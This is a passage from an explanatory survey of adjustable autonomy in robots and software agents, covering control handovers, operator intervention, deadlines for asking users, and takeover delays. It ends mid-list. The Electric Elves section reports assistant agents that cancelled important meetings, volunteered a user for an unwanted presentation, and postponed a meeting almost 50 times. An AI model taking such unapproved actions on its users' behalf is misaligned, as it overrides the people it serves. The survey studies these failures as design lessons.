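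In *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues used 3T to control a robot arm that maintained a mock experiment bay. The arm had to remove a cover, exchange a battery, tighten bolts and hold crystals up to a camera so that a human expert could judge them. Only a person could take off the protective blanket at the start and put it back at the end.

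The user could step in at every layer. In the planner, the user could reassign a task or change its timing and ask for a new plan that respected the change. In the sequencer, each basic step had its own level of autonomy. By default, the software asked before each one whether the person or the robot should do it, but the user could also take over everything or leave all remaining steps to the robot. At the lowest layer, the user moved a wire-frame model of the arm on the screen and then sent the real arm to the same position, while the software still enforced the arm's joint limits.

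3T also differed from EASE in how it determined that a person had finished a task. The Boss accepts the user's click as proof of success. When 3T assigned the blanket to a person, it monitored its cameras until the blanket was off, then moved on to the next task. 3T's method is safer, but it works only for results that the robot's sensors can detect. Kortenkamp and colleagues give the example of a person who forgets to secure a fastener that the robot expects to be secured.

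Another team of 3T users ran the air supply for a crew in a sealed chamber, during the third phase of NASA's Lunar/Mars Life Support Test Program. Schreckenghost (1999), in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, reports four kinds of situation in which people had to intervene: unexpected events and new operations, missing instruments, safety, and cases where the user simply preferred another way of doing the job. Several features of the software made this possible:

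- **Separate monitoring:** the software that watched for problems ran independently of the software that controlled the equipment, so it kept issuing warnings when a person had control.
- **Access to single devices:** the user could activate each hardware controller by hand, or take one sensor out of the loop to calibrate or repair it.
- **Adjustable settings:** the user or the planner could change target values and warning thresholds during operation.
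- **Interlocks:** the system could suspend all control for safety reasons.

Sensor repair is a routine reason to adjust autonomy. Dorais and colleagues mention a 90-day test at the same centre in which the four crew members spent roughly an hour and a half each day on maintenance and repair. Software designed with manual control as an emergency measure would be awkward for a crew that makes repairs so often.

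The developers also learned from the life-support test that they had to change the control software itself. It had to export information about its actions and their intended effects, answer questions, and let people start tasks by hand. An operator's screen added later cannot show information that the software doesn't export. The developers generally advised designing a machine for full autonomy and then relaxing that autonomy one layer at a time, starting at the top. This advice suits jobs that software can do completely, but it is less helpful for a step like removing the blanket, which the designer has to plan around a person from the start.

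### Giving rules in advance

The Boss and 3T both depend on a user watching at the right moment. In *Directing Agent Communities* (2001), Karen Myers and David Morley of the research institute SRI International let a supervisor set rules in advance and change them during a run. They tried this in TIGER, a simulation in which software agents control trucks and helicopters that gather information after a hurricane in Central America.

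The agents are free to act unless a rule restricts them. A permission rule requires an agent to ask before taking certain actions, such as abandoning a survey with a priority above 3. A consultation rule passes a choice, such as where to put a base, to the supervisor. A strategy preference recommends a way of working, such as responding to a medical emergency if it affects more than ten people and its severity exceeds the priority of the agent's current task.

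The designer labels each of an agent's plans with features such as "adopt", "postpone" or "abandon", so that the supervisor can write a single permission rule for all plans with a given label without knowing how the plans work inside. When something happens, the agent ranks the plans that apply and checks the best one against the permission rules. If the plan needs permission and the supervisor refuses, the agent tries the next one, until it finds a permissible plan or runs out. The designer has to make sure that running out of plans is safe, because an aircraft cannot stop and wait as a truck can.

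TIGER ranks rules to resolve direct conflicts, in which one rule recommends an action and another advises against it, but it does not detect indirect conflicts. For example, one of Myers and Morley's sample rules keeps two helicopters in reserve for evacuations, and another allows only helicopters to survey places that trucks will be unable to reach for more than a week. Neither rule forbids what the other requires, but if only two helicopters are available, nobody surveys those places. In *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, Myers and Morley (2002) later classified the types of conflict and proposed methods for resolving them.

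The operator of a soccer robot could give it a rule such as "ask before leaving your own half". The operator would then not have to watch that robot constantly, but the rule would also apply in situations the operator had not imagined, such as when the ball lies a metre over the halfway line with no opponent near it.

### Three points of entry for a team of robots

3T's developers soon wanted to apply its layers to teams of robots. *Designing an Architecture for Adjustably Autonomous Robot Teams* (Kortenkamp, 2001) outlined a project in which robots would act fairly independently, negotiate when their plans clashed, and coordinate closely only when a task required it. More recently, *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) described software of the same name that let one operator supervise several walking and wheeled robots during a mock search for lunar resources in a Swiss quarry.

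The robots share a list of points of interest. Each point combines a location with a desired result, such as a map of the surroundings or a measurement of a rock. A robot r in state s gives every unclaimed point p a score, called its utility:

uᵣ(s, p) = Σ w · f(s, p)

Each f is a feature of the job, such as a reward for work that suits the robot or a penalty for distance or battery use, and each w is a weight the operator can set. The robot looks a few steps ahead, considers the scores its teammates have registered, and claims a point. A behaviour tree then runs the branch for that type of work.

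The operator can intervene at three levels:

| Level | What the operator can do | What the robot still does |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Add, move, assign or delete points of interest | Chooses among the points and carries out the work |
| Task | Send a robot to a position, start a prepared behaviour such as digging a trench, or disable certain actions | Finds the route and performs the movements |
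| Driver | Steer the robot or its arm directly | Keeps its balance, and may block movements that would cause a collision |

The operator can change the level for one robot or for the whole team. A change to the shared list can affect every robot, since they all choose from it. Skipping a job is also cleaner than in EASE. The operator deletes the point, and the deletion does not have to be recorded as a success, because the list records attempts and their results separately.

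The final trial, in February 2025, lasted 40 minutes. Four of the team's five robots took part, because water had damaged the fifth earlier in the campaign. Only the damaged robot could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark them by hand. The robots completed 14 of 17 attempted measurement jobs and had an "autonomy ratio" of 86 per cent, which compares the time they spent working or planning by themselves with the time the operator spent steering or troubleshooting them.

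The operator was nevertheless busy for 78 per cent of the mission, spending 31 per cent of it steering, 27 per cent monitoring and 20 per cent troubleshooting. The two figures are compatible because the operator's time is shared among the robots. If four robots each need direct help for an eighth of the mission, they take up half of one person's time. Scientists at a second workstation also helped by choosing exactly where to take measurements. Oberacker and colleagues consider the workload too high for longer missions and suggest adding a person who only steers.

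Access at the lowest level was useful when a software and network fault kept one robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, from running its behaviour tree. During the repairs, the operator drove Spot around as a mobile camera and used its pictures to help guide another robot. With only mission-level commands, Spot would have been useless until the fault was fixed. The trial shows that three levels of access can work in the field, but it did not measure how much they improve on a simpler system.

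Designers of such systems can learn from two problems with the Husky, a wheeled robot. Its behaviour tree failed to register the jobs it was doing, so the logs show it as "planning" for 81 per cent of the mission, although it was taking measurements for much of that time. An operator who trusted that label might have interrupted a robot that was working well. The second problem came from the weights. The team had seen the Husky's wheels slip on the wet ground and had set a high penalty for long drives, after which the robot favoured points close to where it already was. The penalty was sensible but, like Myers and Morley's rules, had a wider effect than its purpose required.

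### Robots that take orders in language or run a learned policy

Newer robots often accept commands in ordinary language, so the operator doesn't have to learn a menu of task names, but the program still needs those names. In *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, camera software describes the scene as text, listing a battery's parts, their positions and the screws on top of them. A language model uses this text and the operator's request to write several candidate lists of parts to remove. The model then checks the order of removal in a second call, and a conventional program rejects any part that the camera did not detect.

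The operator can intervene by rewording the request, editing the list, changing the goal during the job, or taking control of the arms. The list serves much the same purpose as a task tree, since a person can read and change it before anything moves, but it gives the order of the parts without the reasons for it. A fixed rule catches every invented part, but the order is checked by a language model, which can make mistakes, so the operator still has good reason to read the list.

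Oberacker and colleagues rejected language models for coordinating their robot team, arguing that such models need a continuous connection to outside computers. This objection has weakened, since the battery planner runs a compressed 32-billion-parameter model on a single desktop computer in the laboratory. But the robots in the quarry would still have had to carry such a computer or stay within radio range of one.

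Language also makes it less clear what a command refers to. If an operator tells a group of robots to "leave that", the software has to work out which robot and which task the operator means before it can stop the right one. Designers of systems with several robots must also decide who leads. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Language Environment*, studied this by having people play humans and household robots in virtual reality. They distinguish arrangements in which the person leads, a robot leads, or the lead changes with the task. Their work can help frame a design, but it does not test one because no real robots took part.

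A robot controlled by a single learned policy gives people fewer ways to intervene while it runs. One neural network converts camera images, and often a written instruction, directly into movements. The operator can change the instruction or take over by remote control. The designer can also place a check between the network and the motors, like Crandall and Goodrich's sonar veto. Developers can record an operator's corrections and retrain the network on them, but this changes only later runs.

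A single network lacks the middle layer of separate agents that an operator can inspect, pause or end. Suppose a robot is clearing a table and the operator wants it to leave one cup. In EASE, the operator would end the agent responsible for that cup. With a single network, the operator can only give a new instruction, which may not work, or remove the cup. The operator also has no list of active tasks to show whether the robot is searching for the cup, is reaching for it or has mistaken it for something else. Pausing stops the entire robot, because no task can be suspended separately.

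Learned policies cause less difficulty when they control only the lower layers. B-Human's robots and two of the walking robots built for MOSAIC use learned policies to walk, but a readable program above the policy chooses the destination. An operator can redirect the robot through that program without understanding how the network moves the legs. A designer who wants a network to perform whole tasks can keep part of this arrangement by training it on short instructions, such as "pick up the plate", and having a separate program issue them one at a time. The operator can then reorder or delete the instructions still waiting, but cannot inspect how the network carries out each one.

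### Three common faults

A robot that resumes after a pause may act on a target it calculated before the pause. A soccer robot might walk to where the ball was ten seconds ago. Kortenkamp and colleagues identified this danger when a robot trades control with a person, who might put a tool back at a slightly different angle from the one the robot expects. In an early version of their system, the cameras scanned the work area at intervals, which could be slow and resource-intensive. The later version looked for each object shortly before using it, if the stored position was old or a step had just failed. This takes less work because the robot checks only what it is about to use. The same precaution would suit The Boss, whose pause button suspends an agent but does not update its earlier plans.

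If the operator turns a soccer robot's head by joystick while the robot's search routine is moving it, the motor receives two streams of targets, and the head may jerk back and forth or follow whichever command arrived last. In 3T, the user's joint commands and the sequencer's pass through the same skill to the arm. When the user selects manual control, the sequencer safely stops its current activity and then activates the skills for remote control. The designer of a soccer robot can do the same for each group of joints, so that the operator can control the head while the software continues to control the legs.

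A parent task can undo an operator's change. Suppose a MOSAIC operator steers a robot away from a rock on a dangerous slope and then releases the controls, but the rock is still on the shared list. If measuring it is worth 10 points and each metre of distance subtracts 0.1, moving the robot ten metres away lowers the score by only 1, and the robot may well claim the rock again and walk back. Oberacker and colleagues do not report such a case, but the scoring method allows it. The operator has to delete or move the rock's point on the list, because the robot's behaviour is determined at the mission level. The same could happen in EASE if a user ended a waypoint agent as a failure and the designer had programmed the mission agent to retry.

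This fault appears fastest when a developer redirects a robot by clicking on a map during a practice match. The robot's strategy software keeps choosing a destination as new information arrives. If the click only overwrites the current destination, the next calculation replaces it, and the robot may barely turn before it resumes its old course. The program has to store the click as a separate task that lasts until the robot arrives, the operator cancels it or a time limit runs out.

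## Deciding when control should change hands

The time limit on an operator's click determines in advance when control returns to the robot. If the limit is too short, the robot abandons a good instruction halfway, and if it is too long, the robot keeps walking to a spot that no longer matters because the ball has moved. The right limit depends on things that change during play, such as how quickly the operator responds and how well the robot would choose for itself.

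Control can change hands when the person steps in, the robot asks for help, or a software rule triggers the switch. Designers can combine these triggers, as in mixed-initiative systems, but each relies on different knowledge.

| Trigger | What it relies on knowing | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The person steps in | That something is going wrong, what the robot would do if left alone, and whether there is still time to act | The person is looking elsewhere, trusts the robot too much, or takes over from a robot that was coping |
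| The robot asks for help | How good its own decision would be, whether anyone will answer, and what the interruption and delay will cost | The robot does not detect its own mistake, asks too often, or waits for an answer that never comes |
| A rule makes the switch | A measurable sign of trouble, and the point at which the other party would do better | The sign is a poor guide to who would do better, or control passes to somebody who is not ready |

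A person can react to dangers missing from the robot's model of the world, but only while watching the robot. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, give the example of black ice on a pavement, which a robot's sensors may not detect.

People don't have to watch a robot constantly if it can ask for help, but the robot then has to estimate its own ability. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) calls a robot's assessment of its own decision-making "machine self-confidence" and divides it into factors. Such an estimate can fail when the robot most needs help, because a robot that has misread a situation may give its wrong answer a high score.

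Scerri and colleagues list several rules from earlier research. Under one, the software hands control to the person whenever its uncertainty is high. Under others, it does so when a wrong decision could cause serious harm or when it lacks the ability to decide. These rules are easy to program, but they don't account for whether the person knows any better or is free to answer. Eric Horvitz's calendar assistant LookOut went further by comparing the expected benefit of acting, doing nothing and asking, though its design still assumed the user would answer promptly. The soccer robots of O'Keeffe and colleagues use an even simpler rule, checking only whether a human command is valid.

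### How Friday cancelled the wrong meetings

The Electric Elves project shows what happens when a system isn't designed to handle a missing answer. Each researcher had an assistant, called Friday, that worked in a team with the other researchers' Fridays. It could postpone a meeting, volunteer its user to give a presentation and order lunch. It contacted its user through a window on the office computer, a mobile phone or a handheld device, some of which had GPS.

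In the first version, Friday learned its user's preferences with C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, or branching sets of questions, from examples. Each time a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build one tree for choosing an action and another for deciding whether to ask the user.

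Early tests went well, but when the second tree called for a question, Friday waited indefinitely for the reply. Meanwhile the other attendees sat in the meeting room with no idea whether to start. The developers therefore added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday made the decision itself. Performance improved, but once the system was running around the clock it made some dramatic mistakes:

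- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and forced it to choose.
- Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly but took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
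- Tambe's Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe did not want to give, again after a time limit had expired.

An unanswered question mostly delays the user when one person works alone with an assistant, but in a team it delays everyone whose plans depend on the answer. Handing a decision to the user permanently could therefore leave a roomful of people waiting. Returning it to the software after a fixed five minutes ended the wait, but the software often lacked the information to decide. Friday also had no way to choose a less disruptive option, such as postponing the research meeting by 15 minutes while it tried to reach its user.

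### Planning more than one handover

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe proposed the transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps. Each step either gives somebody control of the decision, usually with a time limit, or changes the arrangements with the rest of the team, for example by postponing a meeting. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

In a short strategy for transferring control, the agent asks the user, waits five minutes, then decides. In a longer one, it asks, postpones the meeting by 15 minutes, keeps waiting, then decides. Because the agent can take control back, it can ask a well-informed person even if that person may not be available.

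To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues use four quantities: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely each party is to reply by a given time, how much the team loses by waiting, and what a postponement costs and gains. The simplest useful case has one person, one agent and no postponements. Let the person's decision be worth H and the agent's A, let replies arrive at a constant rate r, and let W(t) be the total cost of having waited until time t. If the agent asks at once and takes the decision back at time T, the expected value is

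V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ re^(−rt)[H − W(t)] dt + e^(−rT)[A − W(T)]

The integral covers replies that arrive before the deadline, and the last term covers the case in which none does. Differentiating gives

V′(T) = e^(−rT)[r(H − A) − W′(T)]

so the best deadline is the time at which

r(H − A) = W′(t)

The left side is the expected gain from waiting another minute, since a reply arrives with a probability of roughly r per minute and improves the decision by H − A. The right side is the loss from that minute's delay. The agent should wait while the gain is larger and decide for itself once the loss equals the gain.

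In a constructed example, H = 10, A = 6, r = 0.2 per minute and W(t) = 0.05t². This reply rate means an average wait of five minutes, the same average the researchers estimated for users at their office computers. The gain from waiting is 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8 per minute, and the penalty for waiting grows at 0.1t per minute. The two are equal at 8 minutes, so that is the deadline. The person replies by then about 80 per cent of the time. On average, the decision is worth about 9.2 and the penalty is about 1.2, which leaves an expected value of about 8.0, compared with 6 for deciding at once and 7.5 for waiting indefinitely.

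The deadline exists only because each minute of waiting does more harm than the last. If every minute did the same harm, the two sides of the equation would never be equal, and the agent should either wait as long as it takes or not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the person if the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm from waiting does not accelerate.

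The agent can include postponement in the same calculation. Suppose the eight minutes pass without a reply and the agent can move the meeting back by eight minutes, which returns the penalty for waiting to its starting rate. Asking again from that point is worth 8.0 and deciding now is worth 6, so postponing is worthwhile if its own penalty is less than 2. If each postponement annoys people more than the last, that penalty soon exceeds 2 and the agent should stop postponing. The Friday that postponed a meeting almost 50 times did not account for this penalty.

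### Friday's Markov decision process

A single deadline is not enough when circumstances change during the wait. The researchers estimated that users took about five minutes to answer at their office computers, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. A deadline chosen while a user was in the office could therefore become unsuitable if the user left.

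They handled such changes with a Markov decision process, which describes a problem mathematically as a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, and the reward for each action. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. Solving the process produces a policy, which gives the best action for every state, taking into account what may happen later.

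For each meeting, Friday's process had about 2,800 states, recording details such as the time left, the user's location, whether the user had replied and how often the meeting had already moved. Friday could ask, wait, postpone by various amounts, cancel, or announce that the user would or would not attend. The rewards counted the value of the meeting and of the user's presence, minus penalties for rescheduling, keeping others waiting and interrupting the user. A message to a phone carried a larger penalty than a window on the office computer, and an infinite penalty ruled out a fourth postponement. In one typical sequence, Friday asked its user, waited, and then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes when no answer came.

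Users could also impose their own limits. Some stopped Friday from moving meetings into the lunch hour. Others stopped it from making decisions without asking them when they were in their offices at meeting time, because they knew they would answer. In the tested version, combining ten such constraints eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28 per cent.

### What the trial found

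Ten people in the research group used the system heavily from June to December 2000. Their Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. After the Markov decision process replaced the decision trees, none of the four mistakes recurred. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. People sent few emails about late meetings, but some disliked having their location posted on a web page. Some also began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday judged them late and postponed the meeting.

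This is good evidence that the method could work every day for months. It is weaker evidence of how much better it was than the alternatives, because the users included the researchers who designed it, and no comparison group used a different method over the same period.

The researchers also used their estimates of reply times and costs to calculate the value of fixed strategies. The units are arbitrary, so the values can be compared only within each row.

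| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

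The huge negative numbers come from a penalty for waiting that grows exponentially, and their exact size means little. Asking gains nothing in the last row, where the user is hard to reach, many people are waiting, and the user's presence matters less. Friday's actual policy closely matched the best strategy in each row, apart from some extra postponements before it asked.

In a separate test with 3 to 25 randomly generated decision-makers, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70 per cent of cases. It was usually best to hand the decision to the best-qualified party and let them keep it when waiting did little harm. If waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually best to give that party a short chance to decide and then take over. Longer strategies were mainly useful when the harm from waiting was moderate.

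Simple rules can therefore be enough when conditions hardly vary. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would present at the weekly research meeting, and the stakes and pattern of bids were much the same each time. The researchers replaced the Markov decision process for closing an auction with three lines of code that gave the human leader a chance to decide and then took over. In replays of three recorded auctions, the short version closed them with 26, 20 and 23 per cent of the available time remaining, compared with 25, 14 and 29 per cent for the full process. A designer of a soccer robot could likewise start with a fixed time limit and add planning only if the best limit varies a lot.

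### Learning how much autonomy to use

Friday's designers estimated the quality of its decisions in advance. That is difficult for a robot that will meet situations nobody has tested. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, proposed a robot that learns from people's reactions how much autonomy to use in each situation. Their example has four levels:

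| Level | The person's part | What the robot can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | Nothing about its own ability |
| Verified autonomy | Approves or refuses each action beforehand | Approvals and refusals |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches and can take over | Overrides, or their absence |
| Unsupervised autonomy | None | Nothing from the person |

The robot plans its actions and its levels of autonomy together. It uses past reactions to estimate how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override an action, then picks the combination with the lowest total penalty, including a penalty for taking up the person's time. It can choose only from a table of permitted levels and must ask permission before trying any other, a process Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

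One definition of a system's competence is the level of autonomy that would have the lowest cost if the robot knew exactly how the person would react. Competence in this sense depends on both the robot and the person. A capable robot has low competence if a nervous supervisor keeps overriding it.

The results depend heavily on the penalties the designer sets. In one of the later driving simulations by Basich and colleagues, manual control carried a penalty of 10 for the person, supervision carried a penalty of 1, and an override added a penalty of 10 for the system. If p is the chance of an override, the expected penalty for supervised driving is 1 + 10p, which is less than 10 as long as p is below 0.9. Other things being equal, the car should therefore attempt a manoeuvre under supervision even if the chance of an override is 0.8, but this is reasonable only if the driver always intervenes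 in time.

The 2020 paper tested the method on a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. The doors were blue, green or red, and the colours meant different things in different buildings, so the robot had to learn from a simulated person's reactions which doors it could open. On its first run along a fixed route, it asked for approval for 46 per cent of its actions. By run 150 it had stopped asking, performing 87.5 per cent of its actions unsupervised and leaving the rest to the person. It needed about 275 reactions to choose the best level of autonomy almost everywhere it went, and about 375 when the routes varied. A simulated car learning to pass an obstacle chose the best level in almost 90 per cent of situations after fewer than 60 reactions.

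The proof that such a system eventually finds the right levels assumes that the person reacts consistently and does not change habits, and that the robot keeps encountering every situation. In the 2022 simulations, a person with a consistency of 0.8 had to give roughly twice as much feedback as one at 0.9 or 1.0.

Missing information causes a more serious problem. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them, and whose software does not distinguish the two. If a person correctly approves only the push doors, their answers therefore seem random. In their driving simulations, some drivers took over because of bad weather or a queue of cars behind, which the planning model left out. The system then settled on full human control in many situations it could have handled. To address this, Basich and colleagues had the software search for unused sensor information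 that explained the person's reactions and add it to the model. Early tests on a prototype car suggested that even experts have trouble listing all the relevant information in advance.

*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) dropped the assumption of a single, unchanging operator. In its simulation, a drone photographed four locations with help from an operator who might be available, partly available or busy with other drones. The original method, which did not record the operator's availability, learned the best level of autonomy in 78 per cent of situations, while a version that recorded it reached 100 per cent. When both versions planned with full knowledge of their own competence, the new one incurred a penalty of 24 for using the operator's time, compared with 144 for the original. The new version assumed that the robot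 always knew its operator's state, although it is easier to know that an operator is busy than that they are tired.

### Estimating whether the person will override

Competence-aware systems learn how people react to particular actions. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) instead describes the person with a single number, p, the probability that they will override the robot when an override would be useful and the robot has not requested one. This probability is high for an alert operator and low for a tired or overly trusting one. The paper's method, Flip-Team, covers traded control and assumes that both parties want the same outcome. The person can take over without the robot's agreement, but the robot needs the person's agreement to take over.

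The method compares the future cost of leaving the robot in control with the future cost of human control. Call the difference D. An override costs the person h in effort and attention, and succeeds with probability p, so trying it is worthwhile if pD is at least h. The robot could make the handover certain by requesting it, at an extra cost a. That removes the chance 1 − p of losing D, so the request is unnecessary if (1 − p)D is no more than a. Both conditions can hold only if

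p ≥ h/(h + a)

Below this threshold, relying on the person to step in unprompted never makes sense. The designer should instead have the robot request a handover, alert the operator, or make taking over easier. In Banik and Hovakimyan's test, h was 0.3 and a was 0.2, so the threshold was 0.6.

They derived exact switching rules for machines whose motion follows linear equations and whose costs are quadratic, meaning that doubling an error quadruples its cost. They then simulated a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, descending to a target height. Two automatic controllers stood in for the human and the robot. The human's stand-in corrected errors faster but used more effort, and its p was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 at the end.

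| Method | Average total cost | Share of time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 100% |
| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0% |
| Switch to the human when the error is large | 55.3 | 41% |

Flip-Team had a 6 per cent lower cost than constant human control and an 11 per cent lower cost than constant autonomy. The simple error rule did worse than never switching, because it ignored both the cost of switching and how likely the person was to take over. This is a useful warning about fixed thresholds, but the simulation is weak evidence about real operators. Each flight lasted three seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, and Flip-Team changed control an average of 1.8 times per flight, which is too fast for any person to follow. It was also given the correct value of p in advance.

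For robots in real use, Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p from how often the operator overrides the robot. But an operator who sees no reason to intervene produces the same record as one who has stopped watching. The estimate would be more informative if it counted only the moments when intervening would have helped, though somebody would first have to identify those moments.

### When the estimates are wrong

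The constructed deadline example can also show the effect of a wrong estimate. Suppose Friday thinks its user is at the office computer and waits eight minutes, but the user has gone out with a handheld device and now takes an hour to reply on average. The eight-minute strategy is then worth about 3.6, which is less than the 6 Friday would have got by deciding at once, but much better than the roughly −350 it would get with no deadline.

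Now suppose that Friday estimates the reply time correctly but overrates its own judgement. It values its decision to cancel an important meeting at 6, when the decision is really worth −20. The user still replies in time four times out of five, but the fifth case lowers the expected value to about 2.8, when waiting for the user would have been worth 7.5. Pynadath's Friday made this kind of error when it cancelled the weekly research meeting. A designer can guard against it by making the last step of the strategy harmless, such as postponing the meeting or, for a robot, standing still where that is safe.

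The formula also assumes that the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the person has been silent. But someone who has not answered after several minutes may well have left the room, which makes a reply less likely and the best deadline earlier.

Reply times are especially easy to misjudge when several robots share an operator, because each new question delays the answers to the others. If four robots in the constructed example ask at once and each gets replies at a quarter of the original rate, the best deadline drops from eight minutes to two. Asking is then worth about 6.2, hardly more than the 6 for deciding alone. A robot that learned its deadline when it was the operator's only robot would still wait eight minutes.

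## Handing over, stopping and resuming safely

A well-timed transfer of control can still end in a crash if whoever takes over does not know what the machine is doing. In April 2006, a pilot was flying a Predator B, a US Customs and Border Protection unmanned aircraft, when one of two nearly identical consoles froze. The pilot switched control from the frozen console to the other, where a lever that had been adjusting the camera's iris now controlled the engine's fuel valve. The lever was in the position that closed the valve, so the engine stopped. The aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house in Arizona, but nobody was hurt.

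The checklist required the pilot to match the second console's levers to the first before switching. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, lists the failure to follow the checklist as part of the accident's probable cause. The second console was not showing engine data, so the pilot could see the aircraft losing height but did not know why, and could not tell whether this console had frozen too.

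### A handover in five steps

A designer can build the missing precautions into a fixed sequence. For a soccer robot that asks its operator to take over, the steps are:

1. The robot announces the transfer with a sound and a short reason, such as "ball lost".
2. The screen shows the robot's speed and destination, the obstacles it has detected, which protections are on, and what it will do if the link fails.
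3. The operator confirms with a deliberate action, and the robot keeps control until then.
4. The software matches the operator's first command to the robot's current motion.
5. The software records the time, the old and new controllers, and the robot's state.

Confirming each handover prevents misunderstandings about who has control. Such misunderstandings, particularly between students and instructors, have caused numerous aircraft accidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends a spoken exchange. The instructor says "You have the flight controls", the student replies "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats the first sentence. A student handing back control keeps flying until the instructor has claimed it.

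Without such an exchange, each party can believe that the other is in control. Suppose the soccer robot's software releases the legs to an operator who thinks the robot is still playing by itself. The robot may go on walking at the last speed it received, with nobody steering. If both parties believe they are in control, their commands conflict. The allocation authority can prevent both mistakes by accepting commands from one party at a time and showing that party's name on every screen. In an emergency there is no time to wait for a reply, so a flight instructor takes the controls and announces it. A robot's operator needs a command that works the same way.

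The screen has to show the robot's measured state, because a command may not have had its intended effect. In the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, a relief valve stuck open while a control room indicator showed it as closed. Ron McLeod, a retired human factors specialist, told Knowable Magazine that such information misled the operators into shutting off the emergency water supply. The plant would have shut down safely if they had done nothing.

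Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, found problems with transfers of control in almost every unmanned aircraft system. In most of the mishaps, the receiving crew was unaware of some setting. For example, a maintenance worker left the autopilot of a US Army Hunter switched off. The pilot who launched the aircraft steered by hand, but the pilot who took over needed the autopilot and did not notice the aircraft descending until it was too late.

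Williams suggests linking control stations so the receiving one copies the other's settings before the transfer. Joysticks can cause a similar mismatch. If the soccer robot is walking at 1.5 m/s when the operator takes over with the stick at rest, the software receives a sudden order to stop, which could make a two-legged robot fall. The software can instead start from the current speed and limit how quickly it changes. With a limit of 1 m/s², the robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop and covers about 1.1 m, which the operator has to allow for. Another option is to block the transfer until the controls agree, which engineers proposed for the Predator's consoles after the crash. This is safer for a planned handover but could delay an urgent one.

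### How quickly people can take over

People who only watch a machine lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening around it and what will happen next. McLeod experienced this difficulty in a car that could drive itself. McLeod had to keep deciding whether to intervene at a sharp bend on a fast road near home, because it was not clear whether the car would slow down. The car was so reliable that McLeod otherwise had little to do and found it hard to pay attention.

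Most figures on takeover time come from experiments with cars. The car drives itself, often while the driver is busy with something else, until it issues a takeover request, and the researchers time the driver's response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Another data set, of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, had an average of 1.14 seconds.

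Allowing only 2.72 seconds for a takeover would be too little, because that figure is an average of averages and many drivers needed longer. A robot walking at 2 m/s covers about 5.4 m in that time, and almost 40 m in 19.79 seconds. A remote operator may also need longer than a driver, because the operator cannot look around directly and has to wait for the camera picture to arrive.

According to research summarised in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, alerts that combine sight and sound work better than either alone, and drivers take over faster when the alert indicates what they need to do. Drivers also take over more accurately when they have more time to react. A soccer robot could therefore sound a tone and display an arrow pointing away from the obstacle.

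A robot can only warn of a danger it has detected. *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* discusses two fatal Tesla crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, as cases of excessive trust. In both, Autopilot was engaged and the driver was doing something else. Neither the software nor the driver reacted, although there was enough time and distance to avoid the collision. A system that monitored the drivers' attention might have prevented the crashes, because it could have alerted them without recognising the hazard ahead.

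### Steering through a delay

After taking over, an operator steering by joystick has to see the effect of one command before correcting it with the next. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) traces the delay between sending a command and seeing its effect. The command crosses the network, software converts it into joint targets, the joints respond, and the camera picture travels back. A team that times only its software will underestimate the delay.

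Three experiments added delay on purpose:

- In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot under several levels of delay. They drove more slowly and less accurately as it increased, and the first statistically significant drop in both came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The degrees of freedom in the analysis imply only ten participants, so smaller delays may have had effects that the experiment could not detect.
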